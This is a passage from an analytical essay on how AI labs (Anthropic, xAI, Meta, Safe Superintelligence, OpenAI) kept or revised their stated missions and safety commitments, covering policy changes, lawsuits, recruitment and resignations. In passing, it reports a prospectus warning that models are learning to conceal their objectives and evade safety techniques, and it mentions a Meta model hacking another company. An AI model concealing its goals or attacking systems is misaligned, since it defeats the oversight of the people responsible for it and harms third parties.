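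The company kept its existing safeguards, including those meant to stop people from using Claude to make chemical and biological weapons. It also added regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". Protecting models from theft by foreign governments' hackers became a recommendation for the industry.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave the fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic might within two years build models that the old policy required it to protect from state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to protect them in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He didn't think stopping alone would make anyone safer.

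He also described a "grey zone" in which a lab can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large experiment, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argued that a lab that paused in this zone would probably appear to be raising a false alarm.

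This is a good argument against the old policy. Another is that staff have a reason not to declare a model dangerous if doing so would force their company to stop. But neither argument explains why Anthropic let people believe in the promise for so long. Karnofsky accepted that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

Reporters wrote mainly about competition. Semafor reported that Anthropic had "dropped its pledge to pause", and quoted an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Anthropic, a lab known for worrying about AI, now looked more like an ordinary rival to OpenAI and Google. Karnofsky emphasized design flaws, but the reporters' focus on competition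 was fair, because Anthropic itself gave competition between developers as the reason for the change.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, were at first "rather negative" about the new policy but became more positive. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also noted that the old policy started with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if others had none, whereas the new one starts with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

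In their view, though, Anthropic had only three options. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last because they thought it was better to be honest than to keep commitments "that won't be followed in practice". They worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" in the new reports, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

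Even Habryka, one of the angriest critics, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he objected that the company had benefited from the promise and should be held to account for breaking it. In the comments under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound them. Hubinger replied that he had only said the conditions for a pause were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. Karnofsky suspected there was some truth in the complaints but was surprised at how few people could say who had promised them what.

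Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sided with Habryka. He thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, and concluded that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". Hubinger is right that the text always allowed Anthropic to revise it. But few people would call a rule a commitment to pause if the company could delete it once it applied.

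Anthropic's mission stayed the same in February 2026, but the company reinterpreted "responsibly". The purpose clause did not change, and the RSP had never been part of the certificate. In 2023 a responsible developer was one that would stop if it couldn't meet its own standard, except in an emergency. By 2026 it was one that kept competing, reported the risks and pressed for rules that would bind everyone. Anthropic had let the public believe it held the earlier view, though Karnofsky can fairly say that he always held the later one.

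### The dispute with the Pentagon

On the day Anthropic published the new policy, Dario Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, about a different kind of safety commitment. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the history of the dispute from the court's opinion. In January, Hegseth had ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. At the meeting, he gave Amodei until 27 February to accept it, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

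President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk of the kind covered by a 2018 procurement law.

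On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also complained that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed decisions favouring the government in three major cases since 2018.

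In this dispute, "safety" meant limits on what a customer could do with a working product. Neither limit appears in Anthropic's mission, and a reasonable board could have read "responsibly" to allow any legal use. Google accepted such terms two months later. Anthropic's leaders knew the government might punish them for refusing, so the refusal is better evidence of what they thought responsibility required than any of the company's essays. The refusal was also narrow, since the company was willing to sell to the military for almost every other use.

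### The prospectus and the delayed training run

By the summer of 2026, financial reporters were writing about Anthropic mainly as a company that might go public before OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed the company's public benefit purpose fourth among the matters for investors to follow. Anthropic's size justified this treatment. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and Mowshowitz estimated that it had committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power.

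In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company shared this concern. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages described risks. Anthropic wrote that its models were getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they were "may decline". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, and that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended.

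Nolan thought Anthropic's prospectus contained perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". They differed mostly because Nolan was comparing Anthropic with other companies going public, while Mowshowitz was comparing the prospectus with what Anthropic's own leaders say elsewhere. He complained that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

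He may be expecting too much of a prospectus, where lawyers write the risk factors mainly to protect the company from lawsuits. For the same reason, the warnings don't prove Anthropic will act on them. Its business plan is more revealing. Mowshowitz describes its core as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this.

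Amodei (2026) had told the public something rather different in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay. He wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

Five weeks after the filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had chosen on its own to delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced his explanation that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time, above all to protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the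 decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, presented the announcement as a follow-up to Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed a law with five elements, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". So Anthropic was asking Congress to restrict what it had just described to investors as essential to its business. A company can consistently pursue something that it would like the government to limit for everyone, but investors who read only one document and voters who read only the other would form very different ideas of what Anthropic is for.

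Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". He also announced that Anthropic would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

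Others thought the delay was far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction, but Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. It believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was frustrated that Amodei asserted that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs, without really arguing for it.

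### A reason to compete, or a cover for competing?

Amodei justifies competing by arguing that a careful lab at the front can make the whole industry safer, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He concedes that the theory has a "real tension", because a leading lab has more influence over others but also speeds up the field.

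There is some evidence that the theory works. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its RSP, and those frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky believes the policy also strengthened Anthropic's own defences against misuse. But if other labs copied Anthropic's promises, they may also copy its decision to withdraw one, as Williams and Freund fear.

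Skeptics read talk of safety as a way to attract staff, money and goodwill to a company that behaves like its competitors whenever it matters. They correctly expected Anthropic to build frontier models, despite what employees had told them, and to drop its promise to pause before keeping it could become expensive. The founders also stand to become extremely rich, even if they give away 80% of their shares.

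However, a company that used safety only as cover would probably have signed the Pentagon's contract. By accepting the words "any lawful", as its competitors were prepared to do, Anthropic could have kept its government customers and avoided months of litigation. The training delay is weaker evidence. It came when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and lobbying for new laws, so a display of restraint could be useful. Lifland's group also estimated that the delay gained very little time. Still, Anthropic had dropped its promise nine months earlier and had no obligation to delay.

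Safety as a reason to compete is therefore the better explanation of Anthropic's behaviour so far. Its leaders have given up money and some time for safety, though never their place among the leading labs. But their theory would justify staying in the race under almost any conditions, since there will nearly always be a less careful competitor. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince it.

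In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week pause is a borderline case. Anthropic will face a harder test in January if the security work is unfinished and a competitor has released a stronger model.

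## What did xAI, Meta and Safe Superintelligence promise, and did it last?

Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree largely about what "responsibly" requires, but Meta and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) made promises that outsiders could check. Both companies have since backed away from them. Meta, the owner of Facebook, said it would build general intelligence and give it away. SSI, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said it would make only one product. Elon Musk's xAI wanted to understand the universe, a goal no one could hold it to.

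### xAI and the universe

Musk launched xAI on 12 July 2023 with a goal that was not specific to AI. The company wrote on its website that the goal was "to understand the true nature of the universe", according to Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"*.

Reporters were more interested in OpenAI than in xAI's mission. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) began with Musk's hints that he wanted to build an alternative to ChatGPT, and only then gave the mission. TechRadar's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup to, naturally, understand the universe* called the new website "pretty vague" and searched it for clues about a product. Two days after the launch, Musk said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). He also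 planned to sell to consumers and businesses and to work with Tesla and Twitter, according to The Decoder (2023). This emphasis was reasonable, since the rivalry and the products were the only concrete parts of the plan.

Musk connected xAI's mission to safety by proposing to make AI safe through curiosity instead of programming it with morality. He said a "maximally curious" AI that was trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" because it would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, pointed out that this was a simple claim about an AI that did not exist. The argument also assumes that an AI would treat people well because it found them interesting, but biologists find mice interesting and still harm them in experiments.

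### xAI's lost legal status

xAI also made a more ordinary commitment. In 2023 it incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. Peterson, in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, broke the story and compared the structure with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison with OpenAI was loose, because OpenAI was still a capped-profit company at the time.

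xAI's legal purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". This is close to the standard wording of US benefit corporation laws and doesn't mention understanding the universe. But according to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its impact every year and to publish a report, so anyone could check whether it had complied.

By May 2024, xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission. CNBC revealed the change in August 2025, citing records filed with Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk's lawyer seems not to have known about the change, and still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI in May 2025, according to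 a news summary on Dailymotion.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that found the filings, accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it. That is hard to show, because the public first learned of the status from Peterson's exclusive, so xAI can't have advertised it much. Musk's side did, however, keep using the status in court for a year after it had lapsed. Critics also noted that xAI had never published an impact report, but xAI held the status for less than a year and a half, so probably no more than one report was ever due.

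The change may have made little practical difference, because critics say Nevada law already shields companies from accountability to shareholders. It is more significant that the company dropped its only legal commitment to the public and that this went unnoticed for more than a year.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. In a memo quoted by Capacity, Musk gave the two companies a joint mission, "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" and to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". xAI still aimed to understand the universe, but it was now supposed to build a "sentient sun" first. *xAI Blasts Off*, a newsletter article on the deal, called the phrase "presumably a fanciful description of highly advanced artificial intelligence".

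The phrase also suited a business plan. Musk went on to argue that AI depended on huge data centres that needed immense power on Earth, and he wanted to put solar-powered ones in space. SpaceX hoped to raise about $50 billion by selling shares to the public. Fortune (2026) noted that Musk's post did not mention Grok, xAI's chatbot, which some countries had recently blocked for producing sexualised fake images of women. The images caused a scandal, but they did not break xAI's promise to understand the universe.

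By July, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) referred to xAI as SpaceXAI and covered its latest Grok model alongside new releases from OpenAI and Meta. Hendrycks had advised xAI when it launched.

### Meta and open source

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence, open-source it responsibly and make it widely available. Meta already let people download its Llama language models, so the aim extended its existing practice. Meta could point to the word "responsibly" if it later decided not to open-source a model.

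In Meta's public letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that everyone should have AI that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". He wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence "as broadly as possible", but said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Technology reporters focused on that last phrase. In *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*, Bellan (2025) called it a signal "smuggled into the letter". The technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted the passage and added, "Bye bye open source." In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, Nolan (2025) thought Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

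In 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, a model it hoped would help it catch up with its rivals, and kept the weights private. It offered a preview to selected partners and said it might open-source later versions, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*.

On 10 August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that the release came with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg. In the essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon". eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) reported a more specific plan, to open a version of Muse Spark "in the coming weeks".

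When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, after giving the model extra safety training and checking it against an internal risk framework. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model as able to run on a powerful desktop computer. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, saw the release as a conditional return to openness.

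Meta had meanwhile launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it planned to keep proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). So Meta now releases good models openly but keeps its best one proprietary, much as OpenAI did when it released gpt-oss and then GPT-5 in the same week. This is consistent with the 2025 letter and with the word "some" in the essay, but it is a clear retreat from Meta's January 2024 aim to open its most capable system.

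### Zuckerberg's argument for giving everyone superintelligence

Zuckerberg makes Meta's position harder to defend by attacking other labs for secrecy in the essay. He writes that the most dangerous scenario for keeping control of AI would be "leading AI labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". He could answer that Meta isn't keeping Muse Wonder for itself, since customers can use it. OpenAI gives the same answer, which goes back to Sutskever's 2016 email about what "open" meant. Zuckerberg has in effect adopted that meaning, promising free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power.

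His case for wide distribution is about the balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, he argues, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use theirs to fix the weaknesses. Altman gave a similar answer in 2015 when Levy asked about a "Dr. Evil". The argument is plausible for software, where defenders can patch a flaw once they know about it, but it works less well for biology, because people cannot patch their immune systems overnight.

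Zuckerberg replies that few people have made biological weapons so far, and that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge, then we should adjust our strategy". But nobody can recall an open model, as OpenAI argued when it kept GPT-3's weights private, so by then it would be too late. He also says that labs should keep reducing biological risks in their models and that governments should control the physical materials. Those measures would have to work before the first harmful example emerges, but he proposes adjusting the strategy only afterward.

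The essay also redefined alignment as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", which is how Meta makes nearly all of its money. An agent that knows everything about its user and works for an advertising company has an obvious conflict of interest. Zuckerberg promised a private mode that would hide the user's information even from Meta, which would help if people used it. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* asked whether the vision was "too good to be true". Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, covered the essay under a headline that also mentioned that a Meta model had hacked another company days earlier.

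One commitment in the essay could matter more than the rest. Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, so Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review each model against them. But he also acknowledged that Meta is "a founder-controlled company". He controls the votes that elect those directors, so they will probably find it difficult to refuse him for long.

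### Safe Superintelligence and its one product

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In a post quoted by Dataconomy, they called it the first "straight-shot" lab, "with one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". This meant building superintelligence without first selling weaker systems. The founders wrote, "SSI is our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* (2024).

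Safe Superintelligence's founders promised to avoid distraction by "management overhead or product cycles" and to insulate their work on safety from "short-term commercial pressures", according to *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The AP introduced Sutskever as someone who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman, so readers could easily take the new company as a criticism of OpenAI. Fortune (2024) noted that building safeguards for superintelligence had been one of his main jobs at OpenAI.

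In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence. "Maybe", he said. He still saw merit in staying out of the "rat race" because it forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change course because superintelligence might take a long time to build, and because there was "a lot of value" in having powerful AI out in the world where people could see it.

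In explaining the second reason, he said that even most people who work on AI cannot really imagine what a much more powerful system would be like, and that reading an essay about one is nothing like watching it work. He expected governments and the public to act, and companies to become "much more paranoid", once AI felt powerful to them. Over the previous year he had therefore come to place more importance on "AI being deployed incrementally and in advance", and he thought this might affect SSI's plans.

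Patel also argued that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, found the failures and corrected them, and he saw no reason for AI to be different. This is close to OpenAI's case for releasing its models step by step. Sutskever accepted much of the argument, although he had founded Safe Superintelligence partly to avoid working that way.

The Marketing AI Institute concluded that Sutskever had "hedged on this promise". It had taken the launch to mean that SSI would work in secret for years and release only a finished, safe product. Sutskever told Patel that he would release a superintelligence gradually even after a straight shot, and that the only question was what came out first. That may have been his view all along, since "one product" does not rule out a slow release, but few readers of the 2024 announcement would have guessed it.

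He also reinterpreted SSI's product, superintelligence, as a mind that could learn any job, and compared it to a "superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know little at first and would learn by trial and error after SSI released it. If so, SSI could not finish making it safe in the laboratory, because much of what it would know and do would come later.

Seventeen months after the founders put "safe" in the company's name, its meaning was still open. Sutskever suggested building AI that cares about all sentient life, which he thought might be easier than getting it to care about humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so this was an odd goal for anyone who wanted humans to stay in control. Sutskever conceded that it was "possible it's not the best criterion" and said that capping the power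 of the strongest systems would help, though he was not sure how to do it.

SSI has had no trouble raising money on these terms. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever replied that the answer "will reveal itself". In July 2026 it gained access to Nvidia's newest computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In two years it had published no research, and for most of that time its website held little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026).

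That report also included rumours of a first model. One investor said on a podcast that SSI planned to release it in August. Another, whose firm has invested in SSI, wrote that he had just been given access to an unnamed model that would be the year's most important release. There is no sign that SSI had released anything by early December.

### Why the vaguest promise caused the least trouble

Musk's stated mission for xAI, to understand the universe, is harder to check than what Meta and SSI promised. Anyone can find out whether Meta has opened a model by trying to download it, and critics reported that SSI was wavering on the basis of one word from Sutskever. Every new Grok model arguably brings xAI a little closer to understanding the universe, and few people would be surprised if it never got there. When critics did catch xAI out, they relied on a Nevada filing rather than the mission.

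This gives labs a bad incentive to be vague. A company that says exactly what it will do can expect headlines when it changes its mind, even if it has good reasons. Sutskever's reasons are at least partly about safety, and Meta may be right not to publish its strongest model. A company with a vague mission avoids such headlines. Vagueness didn't hurt xAI much with investors either, since the SpaceX deal valued it at about $250 billion.

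Still, the narrow promises gave the public something specific to question. Patel could ask Sutskever about the straight shot to superintelligence because SSI had announced one, and listeners heard the arguments for and against it. If SSI's first product is a subscription chatbot instead, they can ask why the plan changed.

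## Did missions help labs to recruit, and did people leave over them?

Musk told Altman in 2015 that OpenAI's founding announcement was meant to attract talent, and Sutskever defended openness as good for recruitment. Both assumed that researchers cared about more than salary. If they were right, a lab with an appealing mission should be able to hire people for less than its rivals would have to pay.

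Comparing salaries is a poor way to test whether missions attract workers. Studies of pay at nonprofits and ordinary companies have had mixed results, perhaps because weaker workers tend to choose nonprofits. If so, low pay there wouldn't show that workers had given up higher pay elsewhere. Experiments avoid this problem by showing a message about the mission to some applicants and not to others.

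### Experiments on purpose and pay

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two such experiments. In the first, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. She asked 434 American workers for the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute job interpreting images. She then picked a wage at random and gave the job only to workers whose minimum was no higher than that wage, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

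Most of the workers had first read one of four messages about the company's gifts to charity. They asked for 14.0 cents on average and the rest asked for 15.8 cents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect approval ratings, who normally asked for about 7 cents more than other workers but gave up most of that premium after reading about the donations.

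The second experiment used Elance, a site for freelancers, where a real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs. Some of the 79 applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the rest. Extreme bids account for part of this gap, which was $33 when Burbano left out the highest and lowest 2% and adjusted for the applicants' characteristics. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, which may also have affected the bids.

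Neither experiment tested a mission, since both employers were ordinary businesses that said they also did some good. A one-minute task is also very different from a job at an AI lab. But the best workers responded most in the first experiment, and labs compete for the best workers.

Burbano also asked workers how they interpreted the charity message. Those who took it as a sign that the company treated its own workers well asked for less money, but feeling good about working there was not clearly linked to what they asked for. These are only correlations. If they hold more generally, a mission attracts selfish people as well as idealists, and it stops working once an employer is caught treating its staff badly.

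*Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) found that a message about charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, and that the most socially minded workers responded most.

Burbano cites earlier research that is closer to the situation of AI labs. Employers can pay scientists less if they let them do real science, and better-qualified scientists will give up more pay for the right to publish. That supports Sutskever's view of openness as a recruiting tool. It also means that someone who joined OpenAI in 2016 to publish freely may have done so for their career rather than to benefit humanity.

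### What OpenAI's staff say they were told

The most direct evidence from inside a lab comes from twelve people who worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, most of them on safety or policy. On 11 April 2025 they asked the court to accept an amicus brief (a document giving outsiders' views) in support of Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI was then planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business and leave the nonprofit with a stake in it.

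Former OpenAI employees backing Musk's lawsuit said that the nonprofit structure had helped with recruitment and that many employees had joined because the nonprofit's mission inspired them, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). Reuters also reported that executives had repeatedly told staff how important the nonprofit's control was. Altman told staff in late 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was "critical" to putting safety and broad benefits ahead of short-term profit, according to Firstpost's description of the former employees' brief. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reported that some recruits turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted that oversight.

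These recollections come from twelve former employees who opposed the restructuring. Most worked in safety and policy, and they can't speak for the whole company. Still, turning down a job at Google is a real sacrifice. The nonprofit's control of OpenAI seems to have persuaded these recruits more than the mission sentence itself. People who worried about AI could see that a promise to benefit humanity was easy to make, and the nonprofit gave them a reason to believe it.

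One of the twelve, Todor Markov, wrote more harshly in a separate declaration that the Charter had been "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent" without really restraining OpenAI's growth. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reported that he now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. But Markov told her that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

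Markov had started to doubt the Charter because of OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Altman told staff he hadn't known about this condition, and Vox then published documents showing he had signed off on it, according to Futurism. Markov concluded that Altman was "very likely lying to employees" about other important matters, including the company's commitment to safety.

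The exit agreements are good evidence of how OpenAI treated its staff, but weaker evidence that its leaders never believed in the Charter, because people can sincerely believe in a principle and still hide an embarrassing contract. Markov's loss of faith fits Burbano's first experiment, in which workers seemed to take an employer's good works as a sign of how it would treat them.

In the brief, the former employees said that ending the nonprofit's control would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*. OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same", and that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". This didn't address the complaint about control. The restructuring OpenAI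 completed six months later left the nonprofit in charge.

The court refused the brief on 1 May because it "contains factual assertions" and would not help the judge decide the legal questions before her at that stage (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*). She did not rule on whether the assertions were true.

OpenAI (2025) drew the opposite conclusion in a court filing two days before the brief, arguing that the restructuring would let it "better compete for capital and top talent". Both sides could be right about different recruits. Nonprofit control may have reassured a worried safety researcher in 2020, while an engineer with several offers in 2025 might have preferred ordinary shares with no cap on their value.

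### Who left, and why

The first large group to leave OpenAI founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei left at the end of 2020 and took several colleagues with him. People often attribute the split to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, but Amodei has denied this in interviews. He said it was more productive to pursue his own vision of how to develop AI, with people he trusted, than to keep arguing against someone else's. Both sides could have endorsed OpenAI's mission statement, so they disagreed about how to carry it out and whom to trust with it.

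The departures of 2024 had varied causes. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May and wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He also complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI later announced its restructuring, he called it "not what I signed up for".

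Daniel Kokotajlo, who later joined the amicus brief, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment research and do more technical work himself, and said OpenAI had supported that research well. All three left OpenAI, but only two criticised how it was living up to its mission.

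The exit agreements make departures before mid-2024 harder to judge. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. Former employees who did sign may have had similar complaints they could not voice, so we can infer little from their silence. OpenAI dropped the condition after the Vox report and released former employees from it.

In February 2026, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic. *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) reported that he could not reconcile his work with his values, and *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, 2026) mentioned that he also wanted to write poetry. The same week, OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team, which it had set up to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

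Turner and Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind later in the year over the company's contract with the Pentagon. Their resignations are the clearest cases of people leaving over a stated commitment, because Google had withdrawn its ban on weapons work the year before.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September got far more attention. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself, and said he was leaving the industry.

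Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any equity, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That makes it hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic's shares with talk of dangerously powerful AI, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify pushing ahead.

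He was therefore objecting to Anthropic's strategy of competing for the sake of safety, and he didn't say that the company had broken a promise. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, responded publicly that "Jacob is correct here" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026), and kept his job. Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher, Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

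Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. Anthropic's mission gives someone with Hubinger's beliefs a reason to stay, since a careful lab needs careful people. We therefore can't infer from resignations how many employees are worried or how worried they are.

### Missionaries and mercenaries

The departures that labs feared most in 2025 had little to do with safety. In one week in June, Meta recruited four senior OpenAI researchers for its new superintelligence lab, according to Quartz. Altman said some offers were as high as $100 million, although that figure seems to have come mainly from him.

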